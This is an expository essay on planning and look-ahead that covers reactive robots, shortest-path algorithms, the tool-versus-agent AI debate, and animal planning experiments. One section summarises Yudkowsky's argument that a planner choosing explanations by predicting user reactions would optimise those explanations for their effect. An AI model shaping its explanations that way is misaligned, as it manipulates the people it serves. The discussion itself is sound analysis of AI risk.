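The difference shows up when something happens that the designer did not anticipate. Schoppers had imagined a baby knocking over a robot's blocks. Ginsberg asks what he would do if the baby kept moving the first block while he fetched the second. He might carry both blocks at once, fetch them in the other order or lock the baby in the bathroom. A universal plan would keep putting the block back, unless its designer had included the baby's habits among the features and worked out what to do about them. Kirsh makes a similar point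 about robots that must recover from many kinds of failure. They would need a vast set of responses, and he thinks only a designer who used concepts could produce it systematically. That designer would have "compiled his answer to hide the systematicity".

### Tasks about what is absent

Kirsh interprets Brooks's challenge as the claim that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts, and he accepts a surprising amount of this. In a jigsaw puzzle, a player can tell whether a piece fits by looking at it and the gap, and a correct piece never spoils a later one. The puzzle may be visually demanding, but it requires no look-ahead. Kirsh calls such activity *situation-determined*. It works when there are enough cues in view and no action has irreversibly bad consequences.

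He then lists tasks that fall outside these limits:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for events beyond the range of the senses
- using advice or a recipe, which someone else wrote from another point of view
- solving problems, such as making room in a refrigerator for a new pot
- creative activities that nothing in the surroundings prompts, such as much of conversation

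Someone making tea for guests can rely on perception to pour and stir, but has to count the guests first, and how to arrange the cups on the tray depends partly on the route to the parlour. Kirsh allows that a machine with a little internal memory could handle simple futures. It would struggle when two possible futures call for opposite actions, because it would have to weigh them against each other.

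This is a good argument for look-ahead, but a less conclusive one for concepts, which Kirsh defines as parts of thought that one can recombine to describe other things. A route planner can weigh alternatives using only a list of roads. A well-organised kitchen can also simplify the tea-maker's problem. Agre and Horswill's *Lifeworld Analysis* shows how agents can simplify what they have to compute by maintaining conventions. For example, someone who always hangs the keys on the same hook doesn't have to work out where they are.

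*Doing without representing* (Clark and Toribio, 1994) introduced the usual term for this limit, calling a problem *representation-hungry* if the surroundings don't supply enough information to guide behaviour. One kind involves things that are absent, non-existent or counterfactual, such as what would happen if one took the other road. Another involves abstract properties, such as being valuable, which a coin and a painting can share without looking alike. Brooks's robots succeeded on problems that were not representation-hungry, so we can infer little from their success about problems that are. Clark and Toribio proposed a continuum of degrees and types of representation, rather than a strict division between systems that have representations and systems that lack them.

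The philosophers Jan Degenaar and Erik Myin replied in 2014 that responding to something absent does not prove that an animal represents it. A dog can return to a spot where it once found a bone, although no bone is there now. The absent bone can't affect the dog, but the earlier encounter changed the dog, and that change can guide it today. One can ask whether this change is a representation, with content that could be true or false, but the same question arises when the bone is in front of the dog. If perceiving a bone doesn't require such content, they argue, the bone's absence is no reason to think that returning to the spot does.

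Their reply weakens the step from "absent" to "represented". It works better for things the animal has met than for a route it has never taken. Past experience could supply the pieces of that route, but something has to combine them so that the route can be compared with another. Degenaar and Myin can deny that whatever does this has content, but it would still be a world model in the sense that matters for planning, since one could tell from it where each action leads.

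The reactive designs avoided obstacles, crossed offices, collected cans, played Pengo and copied stacks of blocks. A quick look was usually enough to choose the next move, and mistakes either did little harm or could be handled as they arose. Mistakes were most serious in Pengo, but its dangers were visible on the screen. None of these programs chose between two unseen routes or set aside cups for guests who had not yet arrived. From the late 1980s, other groups built hybrids, with fast reactive routines for obstacles and a planner for longer-term decisions. Chapman thought these combined the worst of both approaches, although he accepted that many tasks do require people to make and use plans.

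Brooks's laboratory also built a robot that could return to places it could not see. Around 1990, Maja Matarić gave a robot called Toto a layered control system like Allen's, but one that also built a map. As Toto followed walls, it stored each landmark as a small unit linked to the landmarks next to it. When someone selected a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the links, and Toto followed the shortest chain back to it, without any central program consulting the map.

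## Route planners and search engines

Toto navigated by passing a signal through a network of landmarks. A route planner such as Google Maps does something similar with a network of roads, but it calculates the length of a journey before anyone sets off, and can do so for a whole continent. Most people would agree that this is look-ahead. There is disagreement about whether a program that works out routes but never drives them is an agent, and it is unclear whether looking up a route computed the night before counts as planning.

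### Searching a road map

A driver in town S wants to reach town G. The roads are S–A (4 km), S–B (2), S–C (3), B–A (1), A–G (5) and B–G (8). In a straight line, G is 7 km from S, 5 from A, 6 from B and 10 from C, which lies in the wrong direction.

*A Note on Two Problems in Connexion with Graphs* (Dijkstra, 1959) describes a method that finds the shortest route from the start to each town, in order of increasing length, until it reaches the destination. Below, examining a town means looking up the roads that leave it.

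1. Examine S. The best known distances are 2 km to B, 3 to C and 4 to A.
2. Examine B, the nearest. Going through B reaches A in 2 + 1 = 3 km, so 3 replaces 4. It also reaches G in 2 + 8 = 10 km.
3. Examine A, at 3 km. This reaches G in 3 + 5 = 8 km, so 8 replaces 10.
4. Examine C, also at 3 km. Its only road leads back to S.
5. The nearest town left is G, at 8 km, so stop.

For each town, the program records the previous town on the shortest route found so far. Following these records back from G gives the route S-B-A-G. The program cannot find a shorter route later, because it processes the towns in order of their distance from S.

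Examining C was a waste of time, and on a real map there would be thousands of towns like it. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, found a way to avoid much of this waste. They worked at the Stanford Research Institute, which built Shakey. Their algorithm, A*, gives each town $n$ a score

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the best route found so far from S to $n$, and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance from $n$ to G. Here the estimate is the straight-line distance. A* always examines the town with the lowest score.

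| Town examined | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Score of G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 4 + 5 = 9 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 3 + 10 = 13 | not reached |
| B | 3 + 5 = 8 | done | 13 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| A | done | done | 13 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

G now has the lowest score, so A* stops with the same 8 km route and never examines C. It can safely ignore C because no road is shorter than a straight line, so a route through C must be at least 13 km long. Hart and colleagues proved that A* always finds a shortest route if its estimates are never too high.

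Suppose workers close the road between B and A, and someone deletes it from the list. A* examines S and then B, which offers only the 10 km route. It then examines A, which has a score of 9, and finds G at 4 + 5 = 9 km. Its answer changes to S-A-G without any practice.

In this program, the entries for towns stand for absent states. Hart and colleagues write that each node of the graph corresponds to some state of the problem. While the car is still parked in S, the entry "B, 2" stands for the car being in B after driving 2 km. Instead of starting with the whole map, the program can use a rule that takes a town and returns its neighbours and the lengths of the roads to them. This rule is a deterministic transition function. When the program compares 8 with 9, the 9 is the length of a route that nobody will drive unless a road closes.

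### Routes worked out in advance

*Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing* (Farhan and Koehler, 2026) describes both algorithms as too slow for services on the scale of Google Maps and Apple Maps. A* also helps less on real roads than it does in the example. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) reports that straight-line estimates bring little or no gain when the goal is to find the fastest route. To avoid overestimating the travel time, the estimate has to assume the highest speed possible anywhere on the map, which makes it far too low to rule out many routes.

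Landmarks give better estimates. If a landmark is 20 minutes from one town and 12 from another, the two towns must be at least 8 minutes apart. The service can compute travel times to a few landmarks in advance and use them in every search.

Another method, *contraction hierarchies*, removes junctions from the map one at a time, starting with the least important, and adds shortcuts to replace the routes that went through them. In the example, it removes A and adds a 6 km shortcut from B to G, with a note that the shortcut passes through A. To answer a query, the service then searches from both ends of the journey, moving only towards more important junctions. *Hub labels*, which are faster still, store the distance from each junction to a selection of hubs, so if A is a hub for both S and G, the service only has to add 3 and 5.

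Bast and colleagues compared these methods on a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. The times below are for finding the length of a route between two random junctions.

| Method | Storage (GiB) | Preparation | Junctions examined | Time per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dijkstra's algorithm | 0.4 | none | 9.3 million | 2.2 seconds |
| Contraction hierarchies | 0.4 | 5 minutes | 280 | 110 microseconds |
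| Hub labels | 18.8 | 37 minutes | none | 0.56 microseconds |
| Table of every distance | 1.2 million | 145 hours | none | 0.06 microseconds |

The last row is an estimate for a machine with over a petabyte of memory.

If the full table contains only distances, the program still has to compare the roads out of S. It adds the length of each road to the stored distance from its far end: 4 + 5 = 9 through A, 2 + 6 = 8 through B, and 3 + 11 = 14 through C. This is look-ahead of a single step, since the remaining distances are already computed. A *compressed path database* removes this step by storing the first move from each junction towards every other one. The entry for S is "go to B" for every destination except C. This is the same method as the machine with twenty answers in the five-room building, applied to a real road map.

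Like a robot following a universal plan, a system that looks up a stored route isn't planning, even though a planner produced the route. A contraction hierarchy falls between looking up a route and planning one, because it does part of the work in advance but still searches a few hundred junctions when the driver makes a request.

Stored results also go out of date, as cached values do. If B–A closes, the shortcut from B to G still has a length of 6. But the shortcut comes with a note that it passes through A, which a cached value would lack, so the service can trace which shortcuts depend on the closed road and repair them. (A neural network trained on taxi routes has no such list to correct.)

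Repairs work well after one closure, but Farhan and Koehler consider them impractical when travel times change across the whole network every few minutes. Newer methods therefore prepare in two phases. The slow phase uses only the layout of the roads, which rarely changes. The fast phase fills in the current travel times. Bast and colleagues report that one such method took about 0.37 seconds on a 12-core server to fill in new times for all of Western Europe. Farhan and Koehler speed up the queries themselves, partly by reusing stretches of road that many journeys share.

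A route planner can also store several routes for each journey. *Traffic-Aware Navigation in Road Networks* (2026) tests a method of this kind on the streets of Kingston. For the journey from S to G, the list would contain S-B-A-G at 8 km, S-A-G at 9 km and S-B-G at 10 km. If B–A closes, the planner can cross out the first route and take the second. If every stored route uses the same closed bridge, the planner has to search again from the nearest intersection.

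### Is Google Maps an agent?

A route planner compares journeys by their results, but the driver can ignore its recommendation. Karnofsky (2012) used this fact in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to criticize the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of very advanced AI. He complained that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, when it might be a tool like Google Maps.

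As Karnofsky understood it, Google Maps scores several possible routes and displays the best one. Both a tool and an agent first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows the user the action, its likely results and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all software, and that a tool would have no motive to deceive anyone. He granted that a utility function could be fitted to anything Google Maps does, but this is true of any behaviour, just as an observer can attribute as-if beliefs to a doorstop.

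A reader in the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* described a tool more simply, as a decision procedure with no preferences of its own. The user enters a value for each option, the procedure returns the number of the best one, and the user decides what to do with the result. Other readers objected that anyone with such a tool could easily turn it into an agent, and that people would want to, because agents are faster and more convenient.

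Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that Google Maps doesn't check every possible route. If he were designing it, he would start with the A* search algorithm. If that were too slow, he would try weighted A*, which multiplies the estimates of the remaining distance by some factor. This speeds up the search, but the route it finds may not be the best.

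With a factor of 3, for example, the scores after examining S are 4 + 15 = 19 for A, 2 + 18 = 20 for B and 3 + 30 = 33 for C. The program examines A first, finds G at 9 km and stops, missing the 8 km route. The only guarantee is that the route is at most three times as long as the best one. Yudkowsky argues that the answer depends on the search method as well as the goal, so we can't predict which plan a powerful planner will find just from knowing what it has to maximise.

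Yudkowsky also argued that a general planner would need much the same machinery as an agent, including a predictive model of the world: "The insides would look a lot more similar than the outsides." He considered explaining a plan nontrivial too, because the full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of positions, and the program would have to choose what to tell the user. If it chose by predicting how the user would react, its model would have to include the user, and its explanations would become actions with effects to optimise. He answered Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool by listing cars that correct a skid, factory robots and programs that trade shares, all of which act without stopping to ask for approval.

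For route planners, Karnofsky seems to be right that planning can be separated from acting. Yudkowsky listed four parts of a general planner that nobody had explained how to build: parts to understand what the user wants, model the world, find plans and explain them. In a route planner, these are a box for the destination, a list of roads, a search algorithm and a line on a map. This makes the separation easy, but we can infer little from it about how easy it would be in a system that could plan anything.

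A thermostat acts without looking ahead. A website could perform the same computation if people typed in the temperature of their room and the position of their heater's switch, and the site displayed "on" or "off", but hardly anyone would call the website an agent. The thermostat seems slightly more like one because it reads the temperature itself and controls the heater. Google Maps looks ahead but doesn't act. If someone connects a route planner to a self-driving car, the combined system does both, although the algorithm that finds the route is unchanged.

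### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) makes a related distinction between two things that people call optimisation. *Selection* can try any of its options and get a score for each. Trying a bad one does no harm, because only the final output matters. *Control*, such as Demski's example of a heat-seeking missile, follows a single path through the world, and each step affects which steps are possible later.

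On the road map, A* is doing selection when it tries the direct road from S to A and drops it after finding that the way through B is shorter. This takes only a little computing time. A driver has to use control, because trying a road means driving along it. A detour from S to C to see what is there adds 3 km each way, so the whole journey is 14 km instead of 8.

Demski observes that the best known way to build a powerful controller is to put selection inside it, as chess programs do when they search through many moves before making one. Such a system's selection can only be as good as its model, but its control depends on what really happens. If B–A closed an hour ago and is still on the map, a route planner can correctly return S-B-A-G for that map and still give the driver a bad route.

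Look-ahead needs both a world model and selection, and a system can have one without the other. Demski suggests that a guided missile might track its target with a simple model and then steer by a formula, though he wasn't sure how real ones work. Such a controller would represent where the target is about to be, but it would never compare two courses. Natural selection needs no model of organisms that don't exist, because it tests real ones.

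Demski does not formally define selection and control, and some cases are hard to classify. Even within A*, choosing which town to examine next is a little like control, because time spent on the wrong town can't be recovered. He ends by considering whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and says he is somewhat confused about this.

### Planning for someone else

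A driver and a route planner together have everything an agent seems to need. The driver has the goal and can act on it, while the route planner provides the planning ability and most of the knowledge of the roads. People also divide these roles among themselves. Management consultants make plans for a company whose goals they may not share, and a doctor may treat an unconscious patient according to that patient's wishes. On this view, a system can plan without having goals of its own, as long as someone supplies them.

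The driver supplies only part of the goal. According to *Foundations of Computational Agents*, route planners usually take a destination and perhaps a preference for avoiding tolls or highways, but not the driver's other preferences. A driver might want a scenic route, or one that stays away from a relative's house. If the service minimises travel time by default, its designers chose that goal, and the driver may never have thought about it.

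The same textbook describes what happens when a service advises many people at once. If the road lengths in the example are minutes, and B–A takes an extra minute for every 100 drivers who use it, then sending 300 drivers along S-B-A-G makes each journey take 11 minutes. Anyone who ignored the advice and took S-A-G would need only 9. The planner's model treats travel times as fixed, so it leaves out the effect of the planner's advice. Sending 100 drivers through B and 200 directly to A would make both routes take 9 minutes, and nobody would gain by ignoring the advice. But to find that solution, the planner has to predict what all the drivers will do, which is much harder than finding one route.

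### Search engines

Karnofsky also counted Google Search as a tool, but an ordinary search engine does far less look-ahead than a route planner. It prepares an *index*, which lists the pages that contain each word. If "bridge" appears on pages 5, 9 and 14, and "closed" on pages 2, 5 and 9, a search for both words returns pages 5 and 9. The engine then ranks them.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed a ranking method called PageRank at Stanford in the late 1990s and built Google on it. They imagined a surfer who clicks on links at random and now and then jumps to a random page. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the surfer spends there in the long run:

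$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages, $d$ is the probability of following a link rather than jumping (usually 0.85), and $L(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$. The sum runs over all the pages that link to $p$.

Suppose the web has three pages. X links to Y and Z, Y links to Z, and Z links to X. The equation gives Z a PageRank of about 0.40, X about 0.39 and Y about 0.21. Z ranks highest because both other pages link to it. X is a close second because Z's only link goes to X.

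The random surfer is a transition model over pages. From X, the surfer goes to Y with probability 0.475, goes to Z with probability 0.475, and otherwise lands on X again. All of these next pages are absent states. But the surfer doesn't choose between actions. The model's probabilities have the form $p(s' \mid s)$, with no action $a$, so it can't predict what would happen if the surfer did something else. The equation for cached values takes a maximum over possible actions, whereas PageRank only adds up shares. Each page gets one number, which is the same whatever the user wants to find.

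A planner could use the same link data as PageRank to compare routes to a goal. For example, people play a game in which they have to get from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. If every link has length 1, Dijkstra's algorithm finds the route with the fewest clicks.

Search engines have since added many other signals to their rankings, and they can learn from past clicks how likely people are to choose each result. Such a score predicts whether a user would click on a page if the engine listed it, so it is a little closer to look-ahead. It still resembles a cached value, because it doesn't describe what the user will find on the page or do after clicking.

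### A series of queries

Since late 2024, companies such as Google and OpenAI have offered research assistants in which a language model runs the searches. Suppose someone asks who manages the largest museum in James Watt's birthplace. The assistant has to find the town, then its largest museum, then the manager, and it can't write the second query until it has the result of the first. The state now includes what the assistant has found so far, and each query is an action that changes it. This is control in Demski's sense, because every query takes time and affects which query makes sense next.

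A series of queries can still be reactive. A program that searched for whatever name it had just read might well answer the question about the museum. It would be planning if it compared possible queries by what they were likely to turn up, or worked out before searching that it would need the town to look for museums. Many assistants first write a list of steps, which describes states that don't exist yet, such as knowing where Watt was born. The list alone doesn't show that it guides the searches. One could test this by deleting a step, or replacing the museum with a library, and checking whether the later queries change to match.

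Karnofsky addressed a similar case in 2012, after some people objected that a tool might need to collect data, which is already something an agent does. He answered that a tool would treat its data as fixed, perhaps with a small set of safe actions for getting more, such as sending queries to Google. If it needed anything else, it could tell the user what to collect and why. A research assistant that can fill in forms or place orders does not fit this exception, but one that only searches and then writes a report fits it fairly well, because it carries out its own plan for finding information and leaves every other decision to the reader.

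## Rats, ravens and apes

Researchers can read the list of roads in a route planner's program, but they can't inspect a rat that way, so they mostly rely on behavioral tests. They let an animal learn a task, change one thing, such as closing a door or moving the food, and watch what it does before trial and error can help. The results are hard to interpret because animals also learn during the test, and some simple kinds of learning closely resemble look-ahead.

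### An empty maze

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published an experiment on whether rats learn a maze that has no food in it. The maze was a chain of 14 T-shaped junctions, each with one turn that led to a dead end. Hungry rats went through it once a day. One group found food at the end every time and gradually improved. Another never found food and improved only a little. *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, explains that this was presumably because getting out was itself a small reward. A third group found nothing for ten days, then found food on day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the experiment's data, shows that on day 12 this group did as well as the rats that had found food every day.

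A machine with cached values could not have done this. Its first rewarded trip through the five-room building changed only the score of the last move. A faster version could update the score of every move in the trip, but it would still need about as many rewarded trips as the group that had food from the start. The rats needed only one rewarded trip, so they must have learned something about the maze during the ten days without food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

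Tolman thought that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. In 1946, he and two colleagues reported that rats could use one to find a shortcut. After the rats had learned a roundabout route to food, the experimenters blocked it and added 18 new paths fanning out from the starting table. About a third of the rats took a path that pointed almost straight at the food, but a lamp near the food might have guided them. Duvelle and Grieves's meta-analysis of this experiment and its successors, *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, found poor replicability and little evidence of shortcuts.

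### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981) tested whether a rat that presses a lever knows what pressing produces. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and received another kind for free. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, by making them ill after they ate it, and gave the others an aversion to the free food in the same way. Finally, they returned the lever but had it deliver nothing, so that the rats could not learn from the taste of the food whether pressing was still worthwhile.

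Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats without that aversion. Illness had never followed a press, so a cached value for pressing should have been the same in both groups. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing produces this food, and that this food is bad.

Practice can remove the effect. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less for spoiled food if they had earned 100 pellets during training, but not if they had earned 500. In the more recent *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sugar pellets pressed as much as the controls while the levers delivered nothing. They pressed less than the controls once pressing produced pellets again, so they did dislike the pellets. Daw, Niv and Dayan drew on results of this kind in 2005 when they proposed that a brain has both a model and a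 store of cached values, and follows whichever is less uncertain at the time.

The devaluation test requires only one step of look-ahead, and it changes only how much the rat wants the food, not what the lever does. This distinction matters because a system can adjust to new goals without being able to work out a new route.

### A table of likely destinations

The neuroscientist Peter Dayan described such a system in 1993 and called it the *successor representation*. For each move, it stores the expected number of times the machine will visit each state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. It also learns from experience and contains no list of doors.

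Suppose a machine has often walked from A to D in the five-room building, sometimes through B and sometimes through C and E, and that each trip ended in D. With the same discount of 0.9 per move, its table for the two moves out of A looks like this:

| Move | Visits to B | Visits to C | Visits to D | Visits to E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A to C | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

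If $M(s,a,x)$ is the entry for room $x$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(x)$ is the reward in that room, the score of a move is

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_x M(s,a,x)\,R(x)$$

With food worth 1 in D, going to B scores 0.9 and going to C scores 0.81, as before. If someone moves the food to E and tells the machine, it changes two rewards and multiplies again. Going to B now scores 0 and going to C scores 0.9, so it goes to C at once. (The look-ahead machine gave B a score of 0.81 here, since one can walk on from D to E. The table leaves this out because every trip used to stop in D.)

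Now put the food back in D and shut the door between B and D. The machine can correct the entries for the move from B to D, but the row for A to B still predicts 0.9 visits to D. Nothing in that row records that those visits depended on the door, so the machine walks into B. It has to learn the new entries from experience, using nearly the same rule as for cached values:

$$M(s,a,x) \leftarrow M(s,a,x) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1}(s'=x) + \gamma M(s',a',x) - M(s,a,x)\,]$$

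The term $\mathbf{1}(s'=x)$ is 1 if the move led to room $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $a'$ is the machine's next move. This rule counts visits instead of the rewards that the earlier rule counted. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* points out that this lets a brain get some of the flexibility of model-based choice from ordinary model-free learning.

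| What the machine stores | Food moves | Door shuts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cached values | Needs new trips | Needs new trips |
| Successor representation | Changes at once | Needs new trips |
| List of doors | Changes at once | Changes at once |

The entries stand for absent states, and an observer can read part of the map from them because the 1s show which room comes next. But the machine never works through a route one step at a time.

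Both rat experiments changed the food but not the paths, so a rat with a successor representation would pass them. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated latent learning in a maze like Tolman's. Their artificial rat made 50 trips without reward, then 50 with it. Once the reward appeared, the rat reached the goal sooner than one that had not explored beforehand.

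The simulation also fits a result that a complete map would not obviously predict. In an experiment by Karn and Munn, some rats explored an empty maze until they reached the place where food would later be. The researchers let others explore for just as long but removed them from arbitrary places. Both kinds of exploration helped, but the first helped considerably more. A rat that had learned only which passages connect should have done about equally well either way. A successor representation, however, depends on where the animal has tended to go. Menezes and colleagues found the same advantage for exploration that ended at the future goal.

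### People and changed paths

Ida Momennejad and colleagues published a test in 2017 that separates the successor representation from look-ahead, using people:

1. Participants learned two chains of states. State 1 led to 3, then to 5, which paid a large reward. State 2 led to 4, then to 6, which paid a small one.
2. They then started from states 3 and 4, without seeing 1 or 2 again. In one condition, the rewards in 5 and 6 had swapped. In another, the rewards stayed where they were but the paths had swapped, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5.
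3. Finally, they said whether they would rather start from 1 or 2.

The right answer changes from 1 to 2 in both conditions. Someone who looks ahead using an up-to-date model should get both right, while someone who relies only on cached values should get both wrong. A successor representation still links state 1 to state 5, so someone using it should answer correctly when the rewards are swapped but not when the paths are.

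People changed their preference more often after the rewards were swapped than after the paths were, which look-ahead alone does not explain. But they adapted to the swapped paths better than they could have with a successor representation alone. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people probably combine the two. People could also have updated the successor representation by mentally replaying the new paths between the stages.

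A more ordinary explanation is that people have a proper model but update its paths more slowly than its rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026), which used a similar task, simulated such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for paths. This learner would also cope better with moved rewards than with changed paths, so we can't tell from the difference alone which kind of representation people have.

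In 2022, William de Cothi and colleagues compared rats and people more directly, in an open maze whose barriers kept changing. Both had to find detours and shortcuts to a hidden goal. The routes of both species most resembled those of simulated agents with a successor representation. The people's routes also shared features with those of agents that searched a full model.

### Cells that run ahead of the rat

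The other approach is to record activity in the animal's brain. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, contains *place cells*, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular place. Researchers can estimate a rat's location by recording many of these cells at once, but sometimes the active cells correspond to a place where the rat isn't.

Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster trained rats in a square arena with 36 wells. Food appeared alternately in an unpredictable well and in a "home" well, which stayed the same for a day. The rat had to search for the unpredictable well but could go straight back to the home well. They reported in 2013 that while a rat paused before setting off, its place cells often fired in a rapid sequence that traced a path from its location to the home well. These sequences predicted the route the rat was about to take, even when it had never gone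 home from that starting point before.

This is some of the best evidence that a rat's brain represents a trajectory in advance. John Widloski and Foster later put movable barriers in an arena, and when the barriers were moved, the sequences bent around their new positions. That suggests the sequences reflect changes in the paths, which a successor representation would learn only slowly.

It is less clear that the sequences guide the choice. When Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the bursts of activity in which such sequences occur, rats made more mistakes in a task that required them to remember their previous trip. But the interruption removed every sequence, wherever it led, so it could have damaged the memories the rats needed in order to plan. The direction of the sequences also doesn't always match the choice. In a 2019 experiment by Alyssa Carey and colleagues, thirsty or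 hungry rats chose between an arm with water and an arm with food, and the sequences tended to represent the arm they wanted less. Anna Gillespie and colleagues found in 2021 that the content of replay reflected past experience and did not predict the rat's next choice.

Nick Robinson and colleagues came closer to a causal test in 2020, when they used light to activate selected place cells in mice running along a virtual track. Activating cells that normally fire near the reward made the mice lick for it in the wrong place. This shows that place cells can influence behaviour, but the activation probably misled the mice about their current location. To show that a sequence guides a choice, researchers would have to redirect it towards another destination and see whether the animal goes there, which none of these experiments did.

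### Tools and tokens for later

Experiments on apes and birds test whether an animal can prepare for a need it will have hours later. Two of the best known are reported in *Apes save tools for future use*, by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006), and *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017). In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) went through both procedures step by step to examine how much of the animals' success simple learning could produce.

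Mulcahy and Call first taught orangutans and bonobos to use a tool to get a reward from an apparatus. Then they blocked the apparatus and offered the right tool alongside three useless objects. The ape chose, left for a waiting room, and came back an hour later, or 14 hours later in one experiment. If it had brought the right tool, it could get the reward. The apes did better than the 25% expected from choosing at random.

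As a control, Mulcahy and Call rewarded new apes for bringing the tool back, with no apparatus to use it on. These apes returned with the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call took this as evidence that the other apes had planned to use the tool. Lind objects that the link between the tool and the reward was also less clear in the control, which would make the link harder to learn.

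Kabadayi and Osvath's ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus to get food, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. They also handled the distractor objects, so they could learn that these were worthless. After choosing an object, the birds waited 15 minutes, or 17 hours in one experiment, before they could use it. Two experiments added a small piece of food to the options, which the ravens had to give up to get something better. In one of these, the ravens could instead use the object at once, and they almost always chose correctly.

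### Success without look-ahead

Lind's model is an associative one, meaning that it learns by linking situations, actions and rewards. It stores two kinds of number. One, $v$, is the value of an action in a situation, such as taking a stone when one is in view. The other, $w$, is the value of the situation itself. When action $B$ in situation $S$ leads to situation $S'$, which has an inborn value $u$ (zero unless it contains food, for example), the changes are

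$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - v_{S \to B}), \qquad \Delta w_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + w_{S'} - w_S)$$

Lind set the learning rate $\alpha$ to 0.2, the value of the good food to 6, and every action's value to 1 at the start. Leaving out the small cost he gave to each action, a raven's training with the stone goes like this:

1. The raven takes the stone and reaches the apparatus. The apparatus is not worth anything yet, so the value of taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8.
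2. It drops the stone in and gets food. The value of using the stone rises from 1 to 2, and the apparatus itself is now worth 1.2.
3. Next time, taking the stone leads to something worth 1.2. The value of taking it rises to 0.88, and the stone itself is now worth 0.24.
4. With more practice, the value keeps spreading backwards. After eight successful rounds, taking the stone is worth about 3.1, and after 35 it is worth nearly 6.

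Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*. It is how a dog comes to like the sound of a clicker that its trainer has paired with treats.

Five unrewarded experiences with a distractor reduce the value of taking it from 1 to 0.33. In the model, the raven chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{v}$, where $v$ is the action's value. If it is offered the stone and three distractors after eight rounds, it picks the stone about 85% of the time, even with no apparatus in sight. After 35 rounds, the number Kabadayi and Osvath gave with the bottle cap, the figure is 99%. If a small reward worth 2 is added to the choices, the raven rarely takes it, because the cap is worth almost three times as much. The raven doesn't need to imagine the later exchange to show this apparent self-control.

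A night's delay doesn't make the task much harder either. As Lind points out, animals can remember for a very long time what an object is worth, and a raven still remembers the next day how to trade a bottle cap.

He simulated 500 animals in each condition, using the same learning settings throughout. The simulations reproduced several patterns:

- The animals chose the useful object well above chance.
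- The ravens did better than the apes, since they had more training and had learned that the distractors were worthless.
- The ravens did worse in one experiment with the small reward and a delay, then almost perfectly when they could use the object immediately.
- They preferred the useful object to the small reward.

When Lind removed the value of situations and kept only the value of actions, the model failed. Taking a stone never produces food directly, so the value of taking one could not grow, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the small reward instead. An experiment that rules out only this simplest kind of learning therefore does not rule out learning that also assigns value to situations.

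The model's fit was not perfect. The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones. Lind thinks this might be because the real birds had grown up around people and already knew many objects and experimental set-ups, while the simulated ones started with no experience. In the experiment with the small reward and a delay, the real ravens' results with the bottle cap also fell further than the model's. The worst fit was with Mulcahy and Call's control, where the simulated apes brought the tool back more often than the real ones.

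Lind's model is a version of the machine with cached values. Its choices change only through experience and, as he says, it can't mentally simulate outcomes. His simulations show that the success of apes and ravens in these two studies is not good evidence that they look ahead, but they don't show that apes and ravens work the way the model does. He recommends testing animals without rewards, as Adams and Dickinson did, so that the animals can't learn the right answer during the test.

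### What learning may not explain

Osvath and Kabadayi had already answered other critics by defining flexible planning as "making decisions about futures outside one's current sensory scope" in areas where the animal has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind notes that his model meets this definition. Both the ravens and Lind's model therefore plan if planning is defined by its effects, but this does not show whether either has an internal model of what each action leads to.

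Another reply is that chimpanzees that had often exchanged a token for food did not collect the token when they would need it an hour later. This is a fair objection to the simplest learning account, which predicts that apes take whatever has brought them the most rewards. But *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013), which discusses this failure, reports a similar experiment with two chimpanzees and two orangutans. Apes of both species succeeded after between 5 and 14 rounds of initial training. The earlier failure may therefore have had more to do with the set-up than with how apes choose.

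Markus Boeckle and colleagues published a better test in 2020. New Caledonian crows saw one of two baited devices, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They picked the tool that fitted the device they had seen, and ignored a tool that had been useful before and a small piece of food. A single stored value for each tool can't explain this. But a more complex learner could store a value for each combination of tool and recently seen device, so the result doesn't settle whether the crows were planning.

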